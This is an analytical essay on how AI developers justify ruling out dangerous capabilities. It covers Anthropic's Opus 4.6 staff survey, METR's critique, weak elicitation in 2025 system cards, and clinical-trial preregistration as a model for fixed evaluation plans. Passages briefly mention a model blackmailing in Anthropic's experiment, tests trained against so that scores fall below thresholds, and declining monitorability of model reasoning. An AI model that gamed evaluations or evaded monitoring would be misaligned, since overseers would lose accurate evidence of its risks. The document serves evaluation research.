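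| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Model looks less capable |
| The summary left out that the tool improvements were to be "modest" | Minor | Model looks less capable |
| Only sixteen people answered | Minor | Unclear |

METR called a problem significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion, and minor if it was very unlikely to change that conclusion. By these definitions, it did not consider selective follow-up the survey's worst problem. It worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

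The sample size deserves a little more weight than METR gave it. Even if Anthropic had picked sixteen people at random and all sixteen had clearly answered "no", as many as 17% of its technical staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 5%). Anthropic didn't pick them at random, so the share could be even higher.

Two of METR's significant objections were not about the survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for dangerous research in other fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the argument. Its other objection, which has become more important since, was that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction, progress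 could become dangerously fast even though no model had replaced the researchers.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. By the time it reached this conclusion, METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science.

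This is good news about Opus 4.6 but not very reassuring about the method, because most of the evidence that convinced METR didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. If the rule-out had been wrong, people would also have found out by using the model for a few months.

Other critics were harsher. One commentator, who thought Anthropic was right to release the model, argued that 50% was the wrong threshold because ruling out a danger requires showing that it is very unlikely. By that standard, an employee who put the chance at 10% should have counted against the rule-out. The commentator also asked how many "yes" answers it would have taken to change Anthropic's decision, and wondered if the follow-up had amounted to reminding five people how important it was not to say yes. METR's reading of the summaries is some evidence against that last suspicion. Another critic thought the survey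 violated the spirit of Anthropic's original safety commitments, under which the company would probably have had to pause development.

### Two days, three days, four days

The biology tests on Opus 4.6 needed as much interpretation but attracted much less attention. In one trial, biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task, some with the model's help. Graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, compared with 5.6 for those who had used its predecessor, Opus 4.5. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that the new model had been slightly less helpful, and cited this as part of its case that the model hadn't crossed the next biological threshold.

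But the groups had worked for different lengths of time, as Anthropic itself notes later in the same document.

| Model used | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

The failures fall as the days increase, so extra time might explain the whole pattern. Opus 4.6 could be worse than Opus 4.5 at this task, or it could be better but have had one less day. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Opus 4.6 did better on several other biology tests. On a set of questions about creative biology, for instance, it scored 0.60 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.52.

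Anthropic's conclusion doesn't depend on which explanation is right. The average of 6.6 failures was well above 1.8, the threshold below which Anthropic would have been worried (it had recently lowered the threshold from 4.5, but 6.6 is above both). The trial can't support the claim that the new model was less helpful, and that claim makes the rule-out sound slightly safer than it was. Anthropic was otherwise frank about its doubts, and wrote that the biological rule-out was "less clear for Opus 4.6 than we would like".

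### The missing step in the 2025 reports

Anthropic did publish enough for others to dispute its conclusions. A year earlier, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published results of dangerous-capability tests and concluded that their models were safe enough. They often didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion, an omission that a critic found repeatedly when comparing their reports in 2025.

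In its report on o3, a model it released in 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it reported, o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called the test close to useless for measuring further progress, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. A model with those scores might still be no great help to a novice, but OpenAI didn't explain why it thought so or what score would have changed its mind.

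Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently or completely get people past the main obstacles to making such weapons. Apart from mentioning some open-ended testing by experts, it supported this with six multiple-choice tests, but didn't say how a human would have done on them. Readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was worse than an expert, or better than one but still safe.

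Anthropic decided in 2025 that one new model, Claude Opus 4, might be dangerous and that a smaller one, Claude Sonnet 4, wasn't. It listed many scores and thresholds, but mostly didn't say which ones the decision depended on. It pointed out several times that Sonnet was the weaker of the two, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.

The reports on hacking were no clearer. OpenAI said its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would count as dangerous. For one set of three simulated networks, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model, which had already beaten two of them. DeepMind's conclusion was easier to believe because its models' scores were low, but it didn't say what score would be dangerous either.

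There were also signs that the companies hadn't tried very hard to get high scores. On part of a test of AI research skills, one of Anthropic's models scored 0.21 when the company's staff tested it, but it had scored 0.51 when METR tested it earlier. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 in the company's tests, an improvement only a tenth as large as the gap between Anthropic's and METR's results for the earlier model. (Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable, without explaining why.) DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later allowed the model several attempts and corrected the score to about 0.72, which made the model look more dangerous.

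Anthropic has been inconsistent about one test of laboratory biology. When it assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, it said that models had become too good at the questions for the test to help rule out dangerous capabilities. A few months later, in its Claude 4 report, it said its models were below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning that it had already judged the test inadequate.

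The companies could have defended themselves better by pointing out that benchmarks tend to consist of short, self-contained problems, while real projects need memory, patience and the ability to learn on the job. A model can beat virologists on a written test and still be of little use to someone trying to grow a virus in a makeshift lab. One reader of the 2025 criticism made this argument, but noticed that if the scores are such a poor measure of real danger, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have used them to decide that one of its two models was dangerous and the other wasn't.

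The critic had picked the examples of weak elicitation because they were striking, and admitted that the companies might have unpublished reasons that justified some of their choices. The comparison did not include Meta, which said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking dangers but published no results for critics to examine.

### When the developer took the costlier reading

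Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4, a model it thought might be dangerous, is the clearest case of a company resolving its doubts against its own interest. Anthropic ran a trial in which people spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Graders gave an average score of 25% to participants who had only the internet and 63% to those who also had the model with its safeguards removed. The second score is 2.53 times the first, below Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards of 2.8 times, or 70%. Every participant who used the model made critical mistakes.

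Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic could have reported as under the 70% threshold. But the margin was 13 percentage points either way, so the real figure could have been anywhere from 50% to 76%, and testers with biosecurity experience thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages. Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger safeguards and applied them, including filters that check conversations as they happen, payments to people who find ways round the filters, and tighter security against theft. Sonnet 4 scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points, so even the top of its range was well short of 70%.

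OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer. The company treated the agent as having reached its High threshold in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use the agent to cause severe harm.

Both companies have since done more of this. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed, in the model's system card, that people's ability to monitor the model by reading its reasoning had declined substantially. Nobody outside the company could easily have discovered this second unwelcome finding. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as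 High for AI self-improvement and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as below that level.

Even in the Opus 4.6 case, Anthropic had limited how much its judgement could matter. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, meeting the standard required for models that cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It wanted to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" like the one it later made. It also used the highest score any version of the model reached during training, which made a rule-out harder.

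So the company would have saved very little by ruling out AI R&D-4, because it already had the required security and was already writing the report. That makes it seem less likely that the survey was a way to avoid expensive obligations, though the company could have had other motives, such as not wanting to announce that its model could do its researchers' jobs.

Anthropic treated uncertainty differently in different cases. With Opus 4, it couldn't confidently rule out the danger, so it added safeguards. With Opus 4.6, it wrote that ruling out the next biological threshold was less clear than it would like, but ruled it out anyway. One explanation is that Opus 4 was closer to its threshold. It had reached 63% where 70% would have triggered the safeguards, while people using Opus 4.6 made more than three times as many critical failures as the cut-off allowed. A less flattering explanation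 is that it is easier to be cautious about a threshold when the safeguards for it are ready. The published numbers fit both explanations, and both could be true.

Since Opus 4, Anthropic has applied the stronger biological safeguards to every model of similar or greater general ability without repeating the expensive trial. It now runs that trial only on weaker models, to find out whether they need the safeguards. If staff are tempted to find that a model is harmless, it is sensible to assume the model is dangerous until they have done the expensive work needed to show otherwise.

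### How developers justify rule-outs now

Anthropic's most capable released models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026. They are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards and anyone can use it.

Anthropic now has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same view of Mythos 5.2.

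The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came partly from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on hard scientific problems for up to 16 hours. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without it, and 14 of 16 said so in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

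In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who goes through each new system card at length, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but asked how high the numbers would have to be to cross it. The critic of the 2025 reports had made the same complaint. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes with its overall impression, which makes these decisions ultimately "a function of vibes", though he says they are usually good.

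Mowshowitz disagreed much more strongly about automated AI research, where Anthropic again concluded that its model was below the threshold. A few days before he wrote, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking the possibility of such a speedup for Opus 4.6.

The two sides may to some extent be addressing different questions. Anthropic had based its case on Mythos 5.1 partly on the model being "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". But a model can be much worse than a researcher and still nearly double the speed at which she works. If the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast to control, that speedup matters, and showing that the model hasn't replaced anyone doesn't settle the question. The answer also depends on Anthropic's threshold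 for this danger, which it had revised in August.

Developers also rely more on comparisons with models they have already assessed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it included a section on how the model changed the analysis in its latest risk report, and tracked the model's progress on an index of general capability. This saves a lot of work, since there is little point in starting from nothing if a model is no better than one that people have used safely for months.

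The danger is that small gains can add up unnoticed. If each of ten models in a row is 10% more capable than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as capable as the model the series started from. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic refused to treat one biology test as a strong reason for a rule-out, because comparing each model with the one before can have a "frog-boiling effect". Mowshowitz used the same image about Mythos 5.2, whose biology results he described as a modest improvement all round.

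In some ways the documents have become easier to check. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument as eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's list of threats is good enough, so someone who disagrees can at least say which claim she rejects. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude. Claude is a strange choice of reviewer when the question is whether Claude can be trusted, though its review may still catch mistakes.

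OpenAI has partly addressed the problem of not knowing which tests matter. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". These labels show readers which tests OpenAI relied on, but they prevent it from quietly demoting a test that came out badly only if it assigns them before seeing the scores.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a further, outside check on that model's biological abilities, describes mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct jump. SecureBio, which specialises in preventing biological disasters, had 18 days between first getting access and delivering its final report. It found that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI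 then supplied a version that refused every time. The company readily accepted this bad result, which it could fix within days. Its judgement would be harder tested by a result that would delay a launch by months, and there are far fewer public examples of those.

### Why a weak argument doesn't reveal its motive

The Opus 4.6 survey suggests motivated reasoning but does not prove it. Four of the problems METR found skewed the results in a clear direction, and all four made the model look less capable, which favoured the company's conclusion. If each problem had been equally likely to make the model look more or less capable, the chance of all four favouring the company would be 1 in 16.

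This calculation is less impressive than it sounds. METR was checking an argument that a model was safe, so it was looking for reasons why the model might be more dangerous than Anthropic thought. It had less reason to look for mistakes that exaggerated the danger, since correcting them would only have strengthened Anthropic's conclusion. The errors also weren't independent. A single honest expectation of a "no" may lead someone to write a leading question, be surprised by a "yes" and assume that an unclear answer was another "no".

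Haste could also have produced much of this. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests of Opus 4.6 and analyse the results "under time pressure". A team short of time could quickly survey sixteen colleagues, forget to include an answer below 50%, and chase up only the replies that would cause a problem, all without preferring any particular result. The survey would look the same if the team had done this because everyone badly wanted to launch.

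Outsiders could learn more if they knew what Anthropic would have done with the opposite result. Suppose eleven people had said "yes" and five had said "no". If Anthropic would have contacted the five to check that they had understood the question, it was checking answers because they were in the minority. If it would have contacted the eleven, it was checking answers because they were unwelcome. A system card reports only the actual result, and the people who wrote it may not know what they would have done.

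Disclosure makes companies even harder to compare. Critics could attack the follow-up because Anthropic had published the original answers (eleven, three and two) and explained what it did next. A company that had published only "0 of 16" would have looked more careful.

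## Can a developer fix its endpoints before seeing the results?

Outsiders could have judged Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 much more easily if the company had written down, before sending it out, how many "yes" answers would cross the threshold and whose answers it would check. Clinical trial investigators have to write a plan like this, and researchers have studied how well they follow it.

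### What a trial fixes in advance

A trial's plan starts with the primary endpoint, but investigators usually measure many other outcomes too. Each additional outcome is another chance for a useless drug to appear to work. If that chance is 5% for each outcome and the investigators measure twelve independent outcomes, the chance that the drug appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Someone who chooses the endpoint after seeing the results could report a success from almost half of such trials without altering any data.

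The plan also fixes when to measure. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of the painkiller celecoxib whose researchers reported fewer ulcers after six months of treatment. They left out the twelve-month results, which they already had and which showed no advantage over the other painkillers. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides how long a model may work on a task, since a model that fails after an hour may succeed after a day.

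Investigators next specify the analysis, including which statistical test to use and how to handle missing data. Patients often drop out of a trial because the drug has made them ill, so leaving them out can make the drug look better than it is. Under a common rule called intention to treat, investigators analyze every patient as part of the group they were first assigned to.

Plans can be wrong, so investigators may amend them if they record the date and the reason. Under CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse, authors may change an outcome after a trial begins if they declare and explain the change. Public registers such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the United States created under a 1997 law, keep dated copies of plans that anyone can compare with the published results.

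### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing, but none of the earlier ones.

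Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their investigators could have chosen the endpoint afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. Investigators compared the drug with a placebo about equally often in both periods, so the later drugs weren't tested against much tougher alternatives. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the drop.

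The paper's tables give two more reasons to be careful about crediting registration with the drop. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so most of these investigators registered a trial that was already under way. The earlier trials also more often measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve more easily than it can prevent deaths. This second difference can't explain most of the drop, though, because among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, about 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards. Registration probably contributed to the drop, but nobody can say how much.

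### Who checks the plan?

Registering a plan does little good if nobody checks the published results against it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined the plans and published results of all 67 trials that appeared in five leading medical journals during six weeks in 2015, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58 (87%). The published papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new.

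The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two of the five published none. One response, quoted in *COMPare*, was that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that trials can't be perfectly designed at the outset. That is true, but the team had already allowed for it by counting every openly declared change as correct. The team also declared two outcomes that it added to its own study at the end.

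Goldacre and colleagues didn't try to judge why authors switched outcomes, and some may have been careless. But they cite an earlier review that included eight studies of whether switching helped authors report significant results. It did in half the trials.

Checking one trial took between one and seven hours. A system card can be much longer than a trial report, so an AI developer could publish an excellent plan and depart from it without anyone noticing, unless someone had the job of comparing the plan with the system card.

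### Two closing dates in one trial

The plan itself can also be the problem. The VIGOR trial compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older drug, naproxen, in more than 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The investigators mainly wanted to know whether Vioxx did less harm to the stomach and gut, and found that it did. They also reported 17 heart attacks among people taking Vioxx.

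*Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), published in the same journal as the trial, reported that three heart attacks were missing from the trial's data, all in people taking Vioxx. According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, a company memo showed that at least two of the trial's authors had known about the three cases months before the trial was published. Adding those cases raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0, which implies four heart attacks in the naproxen group.

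Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a prespecified cut-off date. But the trial's cut-off date for stomach events was later, so heart attacks between the two dates couldn't count against Vioxx, even though any ulcers avoided in that period could count in its favour.

It is hard to tell from this whether anyone meant to hide a danger. Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of similar drugs, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the trial's independent monitoring board had chosen the cutoff date for heart data while the study was under way. Merck said it had told the US drug regulator in 2000 about the extra cases, as ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* reported.

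The three missing cases mattered less than how the paper explained the other 17. Even without the missing cases, heart attacks were about four times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen. That was already alarming, but the paper suggested that naproxen had protected people's hearts, rather than that Vioxx had damaged them. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after further studies had linked it to heart attacks. An AI developer could avoid missing cases in this way by using the same closing date for every result. To avoid explaining away a bad result, it would have to decide what it will conclude from one before it sees any results.

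### A registered study of AI safety tests

Researchers who test AI models for safety rarely register their plans. Gringras (2026) did so for an unusually large study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which gives some idea of how well the practice transfers from medicine.

Gringras tested whether a model's safety scores hold when it runs inside a scaffold. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, took four benchmarks that measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first gave the model simple tools, and the second had another copy of the model criticise its answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately, and combined the answers.

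This produced 60,112 scored evaluations, after Gringras excluded 2,696 others, mostly because a provider had supplied the wrong model. The first two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had registered as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The effects varied widely between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

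Much of the loss under map-reduce seems to have come from the way the scaffold split up questions. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from the parts. In a smaller test on two benchmarks, Gringras put the options back, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for a fifth.

Gringras then gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, for another 4,400 evaluations.

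| What the test measures | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 was best at resisting sycophancy in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 was best in open-ended form, so either company could have honestly reported that its model had won. These gaps partly reflect differences in scoring, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while another AI model graded the open-ended ones. Gringras hadn't registered this experiment, and the idea for it came from the main results, but Gringras fixed the design before collecting the new data.

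The registered plan helped Gringras correct the scoring of refusals. It specified that an AI judge would decide whether a model had refused, but in an earlier version of the paper Gringras used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Returning to the registered method changed four of five exploratory findings. One apparent drop of 28.6 points vanished, and another of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6. The rate at which split-up questions seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. The fifth finding, a drop in needless refusals, hardly changed. Registration didn't prevent the departure from the plan, but it let readers see it and gave Gringras a fixed method to return to.

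The plan also contained a serious mistake. Gringras had registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, but they were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention (a standard component of language models). Gringras added a real sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the old questions to check whether scaffolds interfere with ordinary factual recall. The reason for the change is convincing, because a question about self-attention doesn't measure sycophancy whatever the results are. Without such a reason, readers might suspect that disappointing results had prompted the change, since some data collection had already begun.

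Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect the results. If each had only two options, they would allow more than 500 million different analyses. Gringras ran 18 in the main check, which varied three of the choices, and 384 in an exploratory check, which varied nine. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18 and in 249 of the 256 exploratory analyses that included it. Gringras had registered a plan to run between 1,000 and 2,000 analyses. The paper's log of deviations lists the shortfall, along with a configuration error that halved the length of answers allowed with scaffolds.

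One of the choices was how to treat answers that the scoring program couldn't read. On the multiple-choice tests, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 14.7 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and by 10.7 if Gringras left them out. A developer that chose between these methods after seeing the scores could change the reported drop by four points.

Neither registration nor repeated analysis can reliably catch a bug. In a side experiment, a scoring program misread the word "I" as the letter of an answer, which produced a gap of 48 points between two commercial scaffolds. The gap fell to 15 points after Gringras fixed the program. Gringras found the bug by reading the models' responses, and a plan for a dangerous-capability test should require someone to read them too.

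The study didn't test hacking or weapons, so a developer can't assume that changes in format would shift those scores by similar amounts. Gringras also built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Gringras left that model out.

### A specimen plan

A developer could register a plan like the following for one test of hacking ability. The numbers are invented, and a real plan would have to justify its own.

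| Part of the plan | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals with little technical skill use the model to take over a small hospital's computer network. |
| Task | The model starts with one employee's account and must reach a planted file on the main server. It tries this on 40 simulated networks that nobody has published. |
| Model | Engineers test the exact version planned for release, with its refusals trained away. If the company changes the model, they repeat the test. |
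| Elicitation effort | Two engineers spend three weeks improving the prompts and tools on ten practice networks, then freeze the best set-up. The model gets ten attempts at each test network, of eight hours each. |
| Scoring rule | A network counts as solved if the model reaches the file in any attempt. Engineers rerun attempts that crash. If a network still doesn't work, it counts as solved. |
| Rechecking | Reviewers read equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, looking for leaked answers and broken tools. They correct every error they find, in either direction. |
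| Threshold | The model crosses the threshold if it solves seven or more of the 40 networks. |
| Action on crossing | The company doesn't release the model until the safeguards named in the plan are working. |
| Action if the test is uninformative | The test is uninformative if more than four networks don't work, if professional hackers solve fewer than 20, or if an old model known to be harmless solves seven. The company then treats the new model as having crossed the threshold until it passes a better test, which the company must also register first. |
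| Closing date and amendments | All results have the same closing date. Every amendment gives its date, its reason, and the names of those who had already seen results. |

Suppose the company thinks a model would be dangerous if it could solve 30% of all such networks. If the 40 networks are independent and equally hard, a model that good has about a 2% chance of solving six or fewer and being wrongly cleared. A model that can solve only 15% has about a 39% chance of solving seven or more and being held back. If 39% is too many false alarms for the company, it can build more networks or accept a higher risk of missing a dangerous model. It is much better to argue about this before anyone knows how the new model will score.

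For Opus 4.6, Anthropic most needed the rule for uninformative tests, because it had to choose its fallback evidence while it wanted to release the model soon. With such a rule, it could still have used a survey, but on terms fixed in advance.

This rule is deliberately cautious. It determines what the company does when it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous, and the evaluators can still report that they don't know.

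An uplift trial would need a longer plan because it involves people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that participants in the group without AI may secretly use it, and that a company may update the model halfway through. It recommends keeping the same version throughout and monitoring whether participants follow the instructions. For new claims about cause, it also recommends a stricter threshold for statistical significance (0.005, where many fields use 0.05). That makes sense when a company claims that its model helps students, but in a test for danger it makes real uplift easier to miss.

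### What could go wrong with a fixed plan

Models improve so quickly that a test may be useless by the time the company runs it, as OpenAI found with o3 and Anthropic with Opus 4.6. Developers can predict this, so they can register a harder test in reserve and decide in advance what they will do if the model beats that one too. It is more difficult to plan for the point at which nobody may be able to build a better test. A company whose plan then required it to treat every new model as dangerous would be under great pressure to abandon the plan.

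Another worry is that someone will find a better way to elicit the model's abilities after the company has registered its method. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another, and a company that ignored the better harness because it wasn't in the plan would be reporting a score it knew to be too low. The registered effort should therefore be a minimum. If a later method gets a higher score, that score should count once testers have repeated it on fresh tasks, because a team that tries twenty set-ups and keeps the best result will sometimes just have been lucky. Because elicitation methods keep improving, a rule-out should also have an expiry date.

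If a company publishes its threshold, it also gives its own engineers a target. They could train a model to do badly on the test while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. They might do this without intending to deceive anyone, by adjusting the training until the score fell below seven. Keeping the tasks secret from the engineers would help. The company could publish the threshold and the scoring rule along with a cryptographic hash of the tasks, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders who later saw the tasks could then confirm that they were the originals. But the hash wouldn't stop the company from training against tasks it had written itself, so someone else would have to write or keep them.

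Fixing endpoints in advance needn't stop anyone from looking for surprises, which are often the most important findings. VIGOR was designed to study the stomach, but its most important result was about the heart. In an AI evaluation, an unexpected sign of danger should be enough to delay a release while testers try to reproduce it, but an unexpected sign of safety shouldn't overrule the planned test. The standards differ because a short delay usually does much less harm than releasing a dangerous model.

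Testers still have to reproduce the alarming result, because people who search for danger can find it through luck or persistence. Anthropic's blackmail experiment could show only that a model might blackmail someone. To measure how often models do so, the researchers would need to fix the scenario, the number of runs and a control condition in advance, and report how many earlier versions they had tried.

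### Changing the rules

Developers have often changed their thresholds and commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety frameworks without clearly justifying the changes. If a company doesn't publish a change log, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is backing out of a promise.

Some changes are easy to judge. Anthropic loosened its rule when it lowered the cut-off for critical failures in the virology trial, because the company would now worry only if people using a model made fewer mistakes than the old cut-off required. But Opus 4.6 would have passed under either version.

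Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy the unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. The company now relies on a safety case and doesn't detail the decisive tests in advance. Version 3.3 of the policy took effect in May, and in August the company changed the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

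There is a reasonable case for the February revision. If one company pauses while less careful rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, or even worse off. Tests also go out of date, so a policy that names them years ahead could force a company to rely on useless ones. And if a company no longer intends to keep a promise, it is better to say so.

But Anthropic already had rivals when it first published the policy in 2023, and a promise to pause only matters if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the same month and already expected models to cross its threshold for automated research soon. This doesn't prove that the company changed the policy to avoid a pause, since a company also learns whether its rules are workable as it approaches a threshold. In a clinical trial, though, readers would rightly be suspicious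 of investigators who changed an endpoint after seeing results head the wrong way.

A good reason for changing a rule would be just as good if the results had gone the other way. Gringras's reason for replacing the sycophancy questions meets this standard. A company that calls a threshold too strict only after its model has crossed it doesn't meet the standard, unless it has evidence that it would also have accepted about a model that had passed. The same standard applies to evaluators who decide that a threshold is too lenient after a model they distrust has passed, though a company can adopt a stricter rule immediately with less risk than a looser one.

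Ideally, a company would change its rules before it tests a model, or leave the changes to people who haven't seen the results. If it is too late for that, it can publish the verdict under both the old rule and the new one, and keep the old one in force for the model it has just tested. OpenAI could have made its August rewrite much easier to judge by stating what the old framework would have required it to do with Astra, and where the new one differed.

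## When does finding no effect count as evidence of safety?

A drug company has to show that its drug works. If its trial is too small, it will probably find no effect and regulators won't approve the drug, so the company has a good reason to run a large one. But an AI developer testing whether its model helps people make weapons would like to find no effect, and a small, noisy study is the easiest way to do that.

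The usual statistical methods suit a drug company that needs to show its drug works. Investigators start from a null hypothesis, normally that the treatment makes no difference. They reject it only if results at least as extreme as theirs would rarely occur under that hypothesis, usually less than 5% of the time. Such a result is called statistically significant, and requiring one protects patients from useless drugs.

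Statistical power is the chance that a study will get a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. A study with 20% power will miss that effect four times out of five. Such a study wastes a drug company's money, but it gives an AI developer an 80% chance of being able to report "no significant uplift" from a dangerous model.

### Excluding a margin

Suppose 30% of people can do a dangerous proxy task without a model and 35% can do it with one. The estimated uplift is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 14. The interval includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant. But if everyone had agreed beforehand that an uplift of 10 points would be dangerous, the trial hasn't ruled out a dangerous uplift, because the interval also includes 10.

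An interval that narrow requires about 200 people in each group, so this trial isn't small by the standards of the field. To rule out a 10-point difference with the same estimate, the developer would need more than three times as many people.

In medicine, when a new drug is cheaper or gentler than an old one, investigators may only need to show that it isn't much worse. In a non-inferiority trial, they choose in advance the largest loss of benefit they would accept, called the margin, and the trial succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the loss falls below it. An equivalence test sets a margin in both directions, as Gringras did with the 2-point margin for scaffolds. A danger test needs a margin only for increases in would-be attackers' abilities, because a decrease isn't a safety concern. With a margin of 10 points, the null hypothesis is that the uplift is at least 10 points,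 and the developer has to collect enough data to reject it.

| Estimated uplift (95% interval) | Significantly above zero? | Excludes 10 points? | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (−4 to 14) | No | No | Nothing yet |
| 2 (−3 to 7) | No | Yes | Any uplift is below the margin |
| 5 (1 to 9) | Yes | Yes | The model helps, but by less than the margin |
| 15 (11 to 19) | Yes | No | The uplift is above the margin |

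Under this rule, noise no longer helps a developer release its model, but it does help anyone trying to stop the release. No model can pass a tiny trial, or even a reasonably sized one if the margin is half a point. Both sides therefore need to agree on the margin and the number of participants before they see any results.

### Zero harmful runs out of 300

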